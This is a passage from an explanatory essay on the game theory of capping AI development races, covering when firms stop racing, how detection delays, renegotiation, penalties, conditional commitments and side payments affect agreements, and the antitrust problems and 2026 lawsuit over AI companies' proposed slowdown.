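- The *upper bound* is the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if the rival had just stopped too.
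- The *lower bound* is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line, so that it was in effect a monopolist.

The upper bound holds because either firm can end the race there by stopping. The other sees this and has nothing to gain by going on. Both prefer this outcome to racing further, so neither goes past that point. The lower bound holds because the last firm to stop faces a rival at least as advanced as one still at its starting point, and by assumption a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress.

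The two bounds can be close together. In an example where better technology lowers production costs, they are 0.51 and 0.59. The firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times below it. They can't stop together below it, because each would want to go a little further once the other had stopped.

### The level of a cap

Suppose each firm's profit is

(1 + its own technology)^0.4 / (1 + its rival's technology)^0.2,

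and the hazard is 0.05(1 + t) when the frontier is at t. Two calculations show where the firms would like to stop and where they do stop.

1. If both firms advance together, each one's profit grows at the rate (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 + t), because the rival's progress cancels half the gain from its own. This equals the hazard when (1 + t)² = 4, so the firms would jointly choose to stop at t = 1.
2. If one firm advances alone, its profit grows at the rate 0.4/(1 + t). This equals the hazard when (1 + t)² = 8, so it stops at about t = 1.83.

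The rival's technology doesn't appear in the second calculation, so the upper and lower bounds are the same. Every equilibrium reaches 1.83, even though each firm can see exactly what the other is doing.

The table gives each firm's payoff as the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by its lasting profit, with starting profit set to 1. This leaves out what the firms earn along the way, which matters little if they are patient.

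| Where the firms stop | Chance of disaster | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 1 | 7% | 1.066 | 1.066 |
| Both at 1.83 | 16% | 1.033 | 1.033 |
| First at 1.83, second at 1 | 16% | 1.108 | 0.900 |

An agreement to stop at 1 is not self-enforcing, because a firm that expects its rival to comply gets a payoff of 1.108 by breaking the agreement and 1.066 by keeping it. Perfect monitoring doesn't help, because a firm that has stopped for good can't respond when it sees its rival continue. An agreement to stop at 1.83 would hold, but the firms would stop there even without one.

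More intense rivalry widens the gap between where the firms would like to stop and where they end up. If the second exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.2, they would like to stop at 0.41 but still go to 1.83. They would then gain more from a strict cap, but it would be no easier to keep.

The example also assumes that stopping removes the danger. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a risk that persists at whatever level the frontier has reached. A firm then stops only if going further would raise the risk fast enough, so a severe risk that doesn't grow with the technology can't end the race. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level of technology even prolongs the race, because firms that already face a high risk of losing everything have less of a future to protect.

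### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler case in which a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25% a year, and the discount rate is 10% (taking the model's unit of time to be a year). The hazard is 1 a year, so a race is very likely to end in disaster within a few years. In years of current profit, the payoffs are:

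- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 for a firm that stops while its rival races forever

If each firm notices immediately when the other stops, both stop at once in every equilibrium. If noticing takes more than 15 years on average, stopping together is still an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because a firm that stopped would probably suffer the disaster before its rival noticed and followed.

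The fifteen-year limit for noticing that a competitor has stopped is long because racing is nearly worthless at this hazard, so even a small chance that the rival will follow makes stopping worthwhile. If the hazard were 0.55 a year, the limit would be about six years.

With faster detection, every equilibrium in this case eventually ends the race, but each firm would rather stop second, because the second firm gains ground on the first during the delay. With an average delay of one month, stopping second is worth about 0.5 more than stopping first. While both firms race, each loses about 7.5 a year, since the value of a joint stop is 10 and falls at a rate of 75% a year. Less than a month of extra racing would therefore cancel the whole gain from stopping second.

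*Racing to Ruin* proves more generally that if detection is fast enough, the frontier's expected overshoot of the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. The proof assumes that the hazard stays below some limit and that a rival's progress always hurts. The example with stopping points of 1 and 1.83 meets neither condition, so the result doesn't cover it.

### Why faster detection can backfire

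Both firms have so far been sure that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. They measure *trust* by the chance that the rival is not of this kind, and find three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With medium trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria.
- With high trust, stopping immediately is still an equilibrium, and there is an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms both race forever. The limit falls as trust rises.

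The speed of detection moves the boundaries between these zones, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the previous example and each firm thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop. A firm can stop on an agreed date, keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, stop first and hope that a rival waiting for proof will follow, or race forever. The table shows what each plan is worth.

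| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The first two plans assume that a willing rival stops on the agreed date. If detection takes four years, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped takes too long, so each firm prefers to stop on that date if it expects a willing rival to do the same. If detection takes one year, each firm prefers to wait. But if both wait, neither stops, and a firm does worse by stopping first than by racing forever. Faster detection therefore removes the only equilibrium in which the firms stop.

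If detection takes six months, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever, because a rival that is waiting for proof will follow soon enough. The firms can then stop if one agrees to go first. Without that agreement, each may still wait for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's limit on the chance that two rational firms both race forever is about 90% with a six-month delay, and still 30% with immediate detection. Faster detection therefore makes stopping possible again but does not guarantee it.

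This argument against monitoring applies only in a narrow range of cases. With these payoffs, shortening a four-year detection delay rules out early stopping only if the chance that the rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, as detection speeds up, stopping first becomes worthwhile before waiting for proof destroys the agreement. If the chance is below about 5%, no speed of detection helps.

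The example suggests that an agreement may work better if it requires one developer to stop first and the others to follow. If all the developers must stop on the same day, each may want to see the others stop first. A set order avoids this, provided that the first developer can count on the others to respond quickly.

### Threatening to resume the race

Unlike the firms in these examples, AI developers can usually restart, since a paused training run leaves the chips and the staff in place. *Racing to Ruin* does not solve this version of the game, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could support either an early stop or a race that goes beyond the upper bound.

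In the example with stopping points of 1 and 1.83, suppose each firm resumes as soon as it sees the other go past 1, and both then continue to 1.83. A firm that breaks the agreement gets 1.033 instead of 1.108. Keeping the agreement gives it 1.066, which is more than 1.033, so the agreement to stop at 1 is self-enforcing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing at moderate levels of danger relies on the same kind of threat, which a long enough deployment lag could defeat.

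But a firm that carries out the threat hurts itself. Suppose one firm has gone slightly past 1 and its rival has noticed. If both race on to 1.83, each does worse than if they stopped immediately. The firm that broke the agreement could apologize and propose that they overlook the breach, and its rival would have good reason to accept. If a firm expects to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters it from breaking the agreement.

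*Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes by Ray (2006), gives a small example. Two players play the same game twice. If both cooperate, each gets 4, but a player that cheats on a cooperating partner gets 5. The game also has a good equilibrium that gives each player 3 and a bad one that gives each 1. The players plan to cooperate in the first round, then to play the good equilibrium if nobody cheated and the bad one if somebody did. A cheater would gain 1 now and lose 2 later, so the plan deters cheating if the players expect to follow it. But after somebody has cheated, both players would rather have 3 than 1. If they can talk again before the second round, they will probably agree on the good equilibrium anyway. A cheater then loses nothing in the second round, so cooperation in the first round breaks down.

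The developers' ability to negotiate can therefore also undermine a cap, since any group that can agree on one can probably also agree to overlook a breach.

### Punishments that somebody wants to carry out

Two papers published in 1989 independently proposed the same minimum test for a plan that can survive such talks. They were Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. A plan is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it meets two conditions:

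- After every possible history, no player gains by departing from the plan alone.
- The plan never leads to a situation that is worse for everyone than another situation the same plan could lead to.

A threat of mutual racing fails the second condition because all the parties would prefer to return to the cooperative part of the plan. To meet that condition, a punishment has to leave at least one party better off than forgiveness would.

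Farrell and Maskin show that such punishments exist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. If one player cheats, the plan can require that player to cooperate for a round while the other defects, so the cheater gets −1 and the victim gets 3. The victim would get only 2 by forgiving, so it won't agree to call off the punishment. The cheater accepts because refusing would only postpone the punishment by a round. This works if the players give the next round at least a third as much weight as the current one.

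Not every game allows this. Farrell and Maskin also study two firms that collude to maximize their joint profit. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each must receive more than a ninth of that profit for the deal to survive renegotiation. If they compete on price, each must receive almost a third. A firm that gets too little is hard to punish without also hurting the other firm. The same may be true of a developer that gets a very small share of the compute allowed under a cap.

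In *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof behind the general conditions and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter. The arithmetic of the one-round punishment does not depend on that proof.

In the three-developer game, a developer does best by capping when its rivals cap, so the cap doesn't need a threat of punishment. Any punishment would hurt every developer, because 9 is the highest payoff any of them can get. The pacing game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does need threats when the hazard is 0.15 a year, because a developer would otherwise profit by breaking the agreement. The wronged developer could respond by taking a turn at racing while the one that broke the agreement holds back, and would prefer this to forgiving the breach.

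It is much less clear that the offender would cooperate with its punishment. In the example with stopping points of 1 and 1.83, a wronged firm would gladly go to 1.83 alone. The offender would get about 0.900 by holding back but 1.033 by racing too, so it would race. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cheat accepts punishment because the same game will be played again. A technology race doesn't repeat in this way, so a developer that agrees to fall behind may never recover.

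The test is also fairly weak. Playing the bad equilibrium forever passes it, because that plan contains nothing better to switch to. Ray also notes that with more than two players, groups might renegotiate among themselves. The theory therefore identifies some threats that developers shouldn't believe, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones will support a cap.

### An agreement that runs out of time

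A response also has to come early enough to matter. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calls the time available for a country to act on a secret advance its *response window*, and calculates how the window changes while two countries pause. The follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that stayed frozen. This catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on because compute keeps growing.

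The size of the window determines how much monitoring the agreement needs. Gan gives each country the following illustrative payoffs:

| The country's choice | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If one country secretly breaks the pause and the other finds out in time, the other resumes development and both get a payoff of 1.0. If the breach isn't caught in time, the country that broke the pause gets 3.2. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, so a country prefers to comply if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32% (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5). As the time available to catch a breach shrinks, inspectors must look harder to keep the chance that high. But monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

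| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Rate of detection needed (% a month) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 0.70 |

Once the window falls below 6.9 months, just before month 19, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries. Nothing visible has changed by then, since both countries have complied and the gap between their systems is the same as on the first day.

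The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit is about 11 months. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to begin at the baseline monitoring cost. A verified commitment to match the leader's safety research extends the limit to about 25 months, because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan compares these figures with Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for a five-year pause by the United States and China.

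A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter a country that weighs the payoffs as the model assumes, but not one that weighs them differently, because a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. The example also assumes that overtaking the frozen frontier is valuable in itself. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the frontier, but the leader still finishes the race first after the pause ends, so a follower that cares only about finishing first has little reason to cheat.

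Renegotiation could also undermine the threat to restart. Once a country has discovered a breach, returning to the pause would give each side 2.5, while a race would give each 1.0. Gan rules out a return by assuming that a country can't stop once it has begun to advance, and acknowledges that the model leaves out renegotiation. If the offender could stop, it might expect forgiveness, and then a 32% chance of discovery would no longer deter it.

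Even without renegotiation, a threat to resume racing may not be credible if the race is too dangerous. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the scenario behind the calibration, where racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With these risks, a leader that discovered a breach early would rather fall behind than restart the race. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of joint safety research, and the agreement is worth its monitoring costs only until month 10. Such an agreement would need something else to deter breaches for the first six months.

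The time available to respond to a breach shrinks as compute grows, so the kind of cap matters. Freezing the total stock of chips would prevent this, but limiting how developers use their chips, as Larsen and Dean propose, would not. A company that moves compute from research to serving customers still owns the hardware and could move it back.

### Moving effort to what isn't capped

Some responses to a cap don't break it. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, known as capital ships. The treaty capped each navy's total capital-ship tonnage and allowed new capital ships only as replacements. It also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches.

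The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could build. The five navies began to compete in cruisers, and many of the new ships were close to the maximum size. The first two American ships, of the Pensacola class, displaced 9,100 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns each. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan also limited their total cruiser tonnage. Both treaties expired at the end of 1936.

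Inspectors would not have solved this problem, since every cruiser within the size limits was legal. The cruiser race doesn't show that the treaty failed, because it cost less than a race in battleships and the parties eventually closed the gap in the rules. But that took eight years and another treaty, and an agreement on AI might not have that long.

Substitution can also remove the incentive to keep a cap. Suppose all three developers cap their compute but spend the money on other ways of making their systems more capable. This brings back some of the danger and reduces the payoff from universal capping from 9 to 7.5. A developer that races while the others cap was already exposed to most of the danger, so it loses less, perhaps 0.3, and gets 7.7. Racing is then better than capping even when both rivals keep the agreement.

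The most obvious substitute for capped compute is algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability out of the same chips. A developer with less compute has a stronger reason to look for those methods, and an inspector who counts chips won't see them.

How much this weakens a cap depends on how closely research progress follows compute. Gan assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, a reduction of 70%. On Gan's assumption, this would slow progress by only about 45%. The slowdown would be 70% if progress were proportional to compute, and about 26% if it were proportional to the fourth root. Because the square root is an assumption, the effect of the proposed cap is very uncertain.

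A cap on the share of compute used for research also allows more research compute as the total grows. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's calibration, a company that cuts its research share from 64% to 19% will have as much research compute as it had before the agreement after about ten and a half months. It will still be progressing more slowly than it would have without the cap.

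AI systems that help with research make this harder still. In Gan's model, research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff period, and it is already about three times as productive when capability is halfway to its final level. By then, a company under Larsen and Dean's cap would be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as an uncapped company did at the start, even if its compute hadn't grown.

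One answer is to make developers disclose their research methods as well as their chips, as Plan A would. But ideas that a developer reveals to inspectors may reach its rivals. The follower in Gan's calibration initially gets about 81% of its progress from learning from the leader. More openness could therefore shorten the response window that the inspections are meant to protect.

Another answer is to limit results instead of inputs. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would cover improvements from better algorithms as well as from extra compute. But a developer at the limit could still make its model more capable by training it further on particular tasks or giving it better tools, neither of which has to improve its ability to predict the next token.

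## Penalties, conditional commitments and the law

A threat to resume the race is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the developer that made it. A binding commitment avoids this problem because it is in place before anyone chooses. The simplest kind is a penalty that an outside party collects from any developer that races.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the three-developer game, a fine of 5 for racing makes capping dominant. Any penalty above 4 does the same, because a developer never gains more than 4 by racing instead of capping.

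A smaller penalty may be enough. A developer that thinks it equally likely that two, one or none of its rivals will cap expects to gain 2 by racing rather than capping, so any penalty above 2 makes capping better. This belief determines the outcome of the global game, so a penalty of 2.5 changes the predicted outcome from all racing to all capping, even though it would not deter a developer that was sure both rivals would race.

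The next table assumes instead that the two rivals decide independently and are equally likely to cap.

| Penalty for racing | A developer caps if each rival's chance of capping is above | Payoff to each if all three race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 4 |
| 1 | 72% | 3 |
| 2 | 55% | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 1 |

A penalty that prevents racing does the developers no harm, because it is never imposed. But if the penalty is below 4, all developers racing is still an equilibrium, and if they all race despite the penalty, they are worse off than with no penalty.

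These are expected penalties. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fine has to be twice as large.

Penalties can also sustain a cap that promises alone could not. When the payoff from universal capping is 7 instead of 9, racing is dominant, and a developer gains 1 by breaking a cap that its rivals keep. A penalty just above 1 makes the agreement self-enforcing again. A developer that thinks it equally likely that two, one or none of its rivals will cap needs a penalty of about 2.7 to choose capping. Making capping dominant requires a penalty of more than 4.

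A very small penalty may be enough to prevent a race that starts with a few players who would race whatever the others did. In Baliga and Sjöström's example with evenly spread costs, the 1% of players whose cost of racing is below 0.1 are enough to make everyone race. A penalty just above 0.1 deters that 1%, so universal restraint becomes an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because a slight suspicion that somebody will race could still lead everyone to race. With a penalty of 1, restraint survives unless players think more than about 9% of the others will race.

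### Giving up some choices

A developer can also bind itself. It could give a trustee a deposit that it forfeits if it races, which has the same effect as a penalty, or make racing physically impossible by selling its spare chips. Ludovic Renou's *Commitment Games* (2009) studies the general problem, in which players first give up some of their strategies and then play the game with the rest. A cap is a commitment of this kind because it rules out high levels of investment and leaves a developer free to choose among lower ones.

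In the three-developer game, binding commitments work without any agreement if the developers make them publicly and one at a time. Once two developers have committed to cap, the third does best by capping too (9 instead of 8). The second developer commits because it can foresee this, and the first commits because it can foresee both steps. If all three have to commit at once, the problem of trust returns, because a developer that commits alone may get 0 while the other two race.

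If racing is dominant, a developer that commits to cap its investment whatever its rivals do only invites them to take advantage. In *Bilateral Commitment* (2009), Bade, Haeringer and Renou showed that two players can sometimes do better by committing to a set of actions instead of a single one. In an example of this, two developers each choose a low, middle or high level of investment. The table gives a developer's own payoff.

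| The developer's choice | Rival: low | Rival: middle | Rival: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| High | 6 | 4 | 3 |

High investment is the dominant strategy, so without commitments both developers choose it and each gets 3. A developer that commits to low investment gets 0, because its rival then invests at the high level and gets 6.

Suppose the developer gives up only high investment. If its rival does the same, both choose low investment and each get 5. If the rival keeps the option of high investment, it will choose high, and the developer will respond with the middle level. The rival then gets 4 instead of 5, so the developer's freedom to respond gives the rival a reason to give up high investment too.

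Even so, a developer that expects its rival to give up nothing would rather give up nothing itself (3 instead of 2). There are again two equilibria, and each developer now has to guess whether its rival will commit. Bade, Haeringer and Renou also found that the outcomes players can reach this way are almost always inefficient, and that committing in small steps does not let them reach any more.

### Capping only if the others cap

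A developer could avoid the risk of committing alone by making its commitment conditional. Suppose each of the three developers can sign a contract that obliges them to cap only once all three have signed. A developer that signs first risks nothing, because the contract has no force until the others sign. If they do, everyone gets 9. Signing never leaves a developer worse off than refusing, so it no longer needs the 87% confidence that a bare promise requires.

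The contract works even when racing is the dominant strategy. If each of the three developers gets 7 when all of them cap, a developer that refuses to sign gets 4, because its refusal leaves all three free to race.

Conditional commitments are hard to define because they can be circular. If two developers each say "I will cap if you cap", both keep their word whether they both cap or both race. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet addressed this circularity in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). In their model, each player picks a commitment device whose instructions can depend on the device the other player picked, and the devices are designed so that every pair leads to a definite result. Players may also decline to commit.

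They proved that two players with suitable devices can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. In the one-shot version of Fudenberg and Koh's game at a hazard of 0.15, where racing is dominant, these combinations include 5 each from pacing, 4 each from racing, and 6 each from a coin toss that decides which developer races while the other holds back. The theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible, but not that it is more likely than the alternatives.

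It also requires each player's commitment to be readable, so that the other's device can respond to it, and binding, so that nobody can change course after seeing the result. A chief executive's statement that a company will slow down if its competitors do meets neither requirement, because it doesn't specify what counts as slowing down or who decides whether the competitors have done so, and the company can withdraw it.

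Developers that sign a conditional contract may also be tempted to replace it with a weaker one. Suppose a contract in the earlier five-developer example takes effect only if all five sign, and one refuses. The other four would still gain by signing a new contract among themselves, and the holdout would then do better than if it had signed. The requirement that everyone sign is therefore credible only if the others can't renegotiate.

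### Paying rivals to hold back

Developers could also pay one another to cap investment. Goranko and Turrini, in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*, study games in which players can first make binding offers to pay another player a fixed amount for choosing a particular strategy. The recipient can still ignore the offer.

In their first example, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the first player offers to pay the second 2 for cooperating, the second cooperates and the first defects, which leaves the first with 3 and the second with 2. The second player then gains by making the same offer. Cooperation is now dominant for both, the two payments cancel out, and each gets 4.

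Goranko and Turrini's second example changes only the payoff from mutual defection, which rises from 1 to 3. A player now has to offer more than 3 to make the other cooperate. The player making the offer would still defect and would end up with less than 2, which is worse than the 3 it gets from mutual defection, so neither player has a reason to go first. Their solution is a conditional offer, in which one player offers 3 for cooperation on condition that the other offers 3 too, and owes nothing if the other refuses.

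A developer in the three-developer game can't use simple offers to end the race either. It would have to pay each rival more than 4 to make capping dominant for both, which would leave it less than 1 of the 9 it gets when everyone caps.

A promise of compensation would be much cheaper. Suppose the developer tells each rival, "If you cap and anyone races, I will pay you 5." A rival that caps now gets 9, 8 or 5 if two, one or none of the others cap, and a rival that races gets 8, 6 or 4. Capping is dominant for both rivals, so the developer caps as well and pays nothing. However, the developer takes on its rivals' risk from capping. If one rival races by mistake, the developer gets only 3 and owes 5 to the other.

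In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied side payments that can depend on what every player does, not just on the recipient's choice. They found that these payments don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even when contracts cost nothing to write and everybody knows the payoffs. Players use their offers to increase their own payoff, which doesn't necessarily increase the total.

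Another difficulty is that side payments move the free-rider problem from capping to paying, as the five-developer example shows. A developer there loses 1.5 by capping alone, so it would cap for a payment slightly above that. Its restraint is worth 1 to each of the other four, so they could easily raise the money together. But none of them gains by paying the whole amount, and each would prefer the other three to pay. A small contribution achieves nothing if nobody else contributes.

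Goranko and Turrini add that payments work only if players can transfer what they care about. One prisoner can't serve another's sentence, for example. A developer can compensate a rival for lost revenue, but not for exposure to a catastrophe.

### Sanctions for broken pledges

The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira modelled voluntary agreements to develop AI safely in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Developers could join an agreement or stay out, and either their peers or a government punished those that joined and then broke it. The model was evolutionary, meaning that developers copied strategies that had done well for others instead of working out the best response.

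They found that punishing all risky development could backfire, because in some conditions society benefits when developers take risks to innovate faster. Punishing only broken pledges led to good outcomes in all the short races they considered. This supports letting companies choose whether to make a pledge, but not whether to keep it, because the result depends on the sanctions. The finding also describes what spreads through a population over many interactions, and a few companies in a one-time race would have much less opportunity to learn by imitation.

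Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that such schemes need a regulator and no world government exists to provide one. He proposes a matchmaker that helps pairs of AI labs share compute, data and research, and charges a fee for each deal. The fee, which funds safety research, is meant to equal the harm the deal causes by bringing AGI closer. Labs take part because finding and negotiating such deals themselves would cost more. A pair that bypasses the matchmaker saves the fee but may lose access to future deals.

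The aim is to make AGI safe enough to eliminate Tan's "suicide region", in which players deploy at an expected loss because they don't want a rival to go first. Kapelko proves that the region disappears in finite time if the research doesn't also speed up capabilities too much. If it does, more deals make things worse. The proof also assumes that the second-place player gets some share of the value. With a share of 20%, a catastrophe cost of 100 and a deployment cost of 10, the region disappears once AGI is about 97% likely to be safe. If the winner takes everything, the region never fully disappears. The scheme doesn't limit investment, and the deals themselves accelerate the race.

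### Why competitors may not be free to agree

Many of these devices are contracts between competitors. In the United States, competitors that agree to restrict development risk breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against anticompetitive agreements. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the Supreme Court reads the act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, and that courts judge these in two ways:

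- Under the *per se* rule, an agreement is illegal whatever its actual effects. This covers price-fixing, bid-rigging and "naked" restrictions on output, whose only purpose is to limit competition.
- Under the *rule of reason*, a court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

A court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight think a safety motive is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a naked restraint of trade. They see a collective promise to slow down as very different from a joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. Existing protections for joint research only partly cover pacing agreements.

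In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that it couldn't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An AI developer that defends a cap by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument, although the danger it has in mind is much greater.

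Antitrust liability acts as a penalty on agreeing to cap. Suppose the three developers expect lawsuits to cost each of them 1.5 if they all cap under an agreement, but a developer that openly ignored the agreement would escape this cost. Each would then get 7.5 instead of 9 if all three capped, but 8 by racing while the others capped, so the agreement would no longer be self-enforcing. If the developers were liable for agreeing, whether or not they complied, the cost would not affect their choice between capping and racing, but it might stop them from agreeing at all.

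A company may legally slow down on its own, even if its competitors do the same. Developers could therefore hold back without an agreement if each worked out separately, as Ambrus supposes, that all of them prefer the cap. Developers that need an assurance from their rivals face more legal risk, because asking for one and receiving it may be evidence of an illegal agreement. A court is also unlikely to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, which deprives developers of the most obvious way to make a conditional commitment binding.

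### The request for an exemption

In his September 12, 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei said it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, discussions between the companies. He asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Officials seem to have received a wider request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

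Officials were mostly skeptical of an antitrust exemption, according to replies collected by Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety, and offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. The department is reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, former heads of the same agencies, also saw no need for an exemption.

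The forms of protection under discussion vary in strength. An *exemption* takes some conduct outside the antitrust laws, and an agency can't create a new one without Congress. A *safe harbor* protects conduct that meets stated conditions. *Guidance* only explains how an agency intends to enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive, but it doesn't stop private parties from suing.

Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity in which the two agencies reassured companies that they could generally share technical information about threats, as opposed to prices, output or business plans. According to the Mondaq article, AI developers could treat information about model vulnerabilities and incidents in much the same way. Discussions of training investment, release dates or the pace of development are harder to defend, because they concern decisions that competitors are supposed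 to make independently.

An exemption's effect on credibility would also depend on its scope. A waiver that covered only conversations would make cheap talk legal, and a developer planning to race would take part as readily as any other. An exemption that let companies sign enforceable contracts would do more, because they could then agree on penalties and make their commitments conditional. But even a complete exemption would only remove the legal risk of agreeing, and would not in itself make racing less profitable.

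### The September lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the AI company led by Elon Musk) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their complaint alleges that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably to Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' theory that the essay was an offer and the replies were a public acceptance. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs said that competitive pressure made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

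The legal case against the companies is stronger the more their statements resemble a real agreement, in which each company's restraint depends on that of the others. Their best defense may be that the statements committed nobody to anything, but that would also give rivals a reason not to rely on the statements.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

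The case was still going on in mid-November, and the rulings reported so far concern procedure. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported on October 27 that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That decision doesn't indicate whether the companies made an agreement or whether one would be illegal.

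### Safety cooperation or a cartel

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Legal 500 reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing and sharing information about threats lawful, but considers a pact between rivals to slow innovation close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. The Legal 500 commentary itself, however, argues that competition should give way to higher interests such as the safety of humanity. It adds that the government should resolve the conflict, and notes that the White House accord gave its signatories no immunity.

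The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gathered anonymous answers from antitrust experts, most of whom rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would soon face demands to accept many other social goals. The Chamber doesn't say how many experts answered, so the replies are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion.

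The theory of self-enforcing agreements applies in the same way to cartels and safety agreements. In both, each party gains from the others' restraint, and the same tests show whether the parties would comply. But the two affect everyone else differently. A price cartel takes money from its customers and gives them nothing in return. An effective cap on AI investment would delay better products, but it would also reduce a danger to the people waiting for them. Whether those people benefit overall depends on how much the cap reduces the danger, and companies that profit from weaker competition have reason to exaggerate that reduction. A limit on dangerous capabilities that left companies free to compete on price and service would be easier to defend than a general agreement to slow down.

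### A cap set by statute

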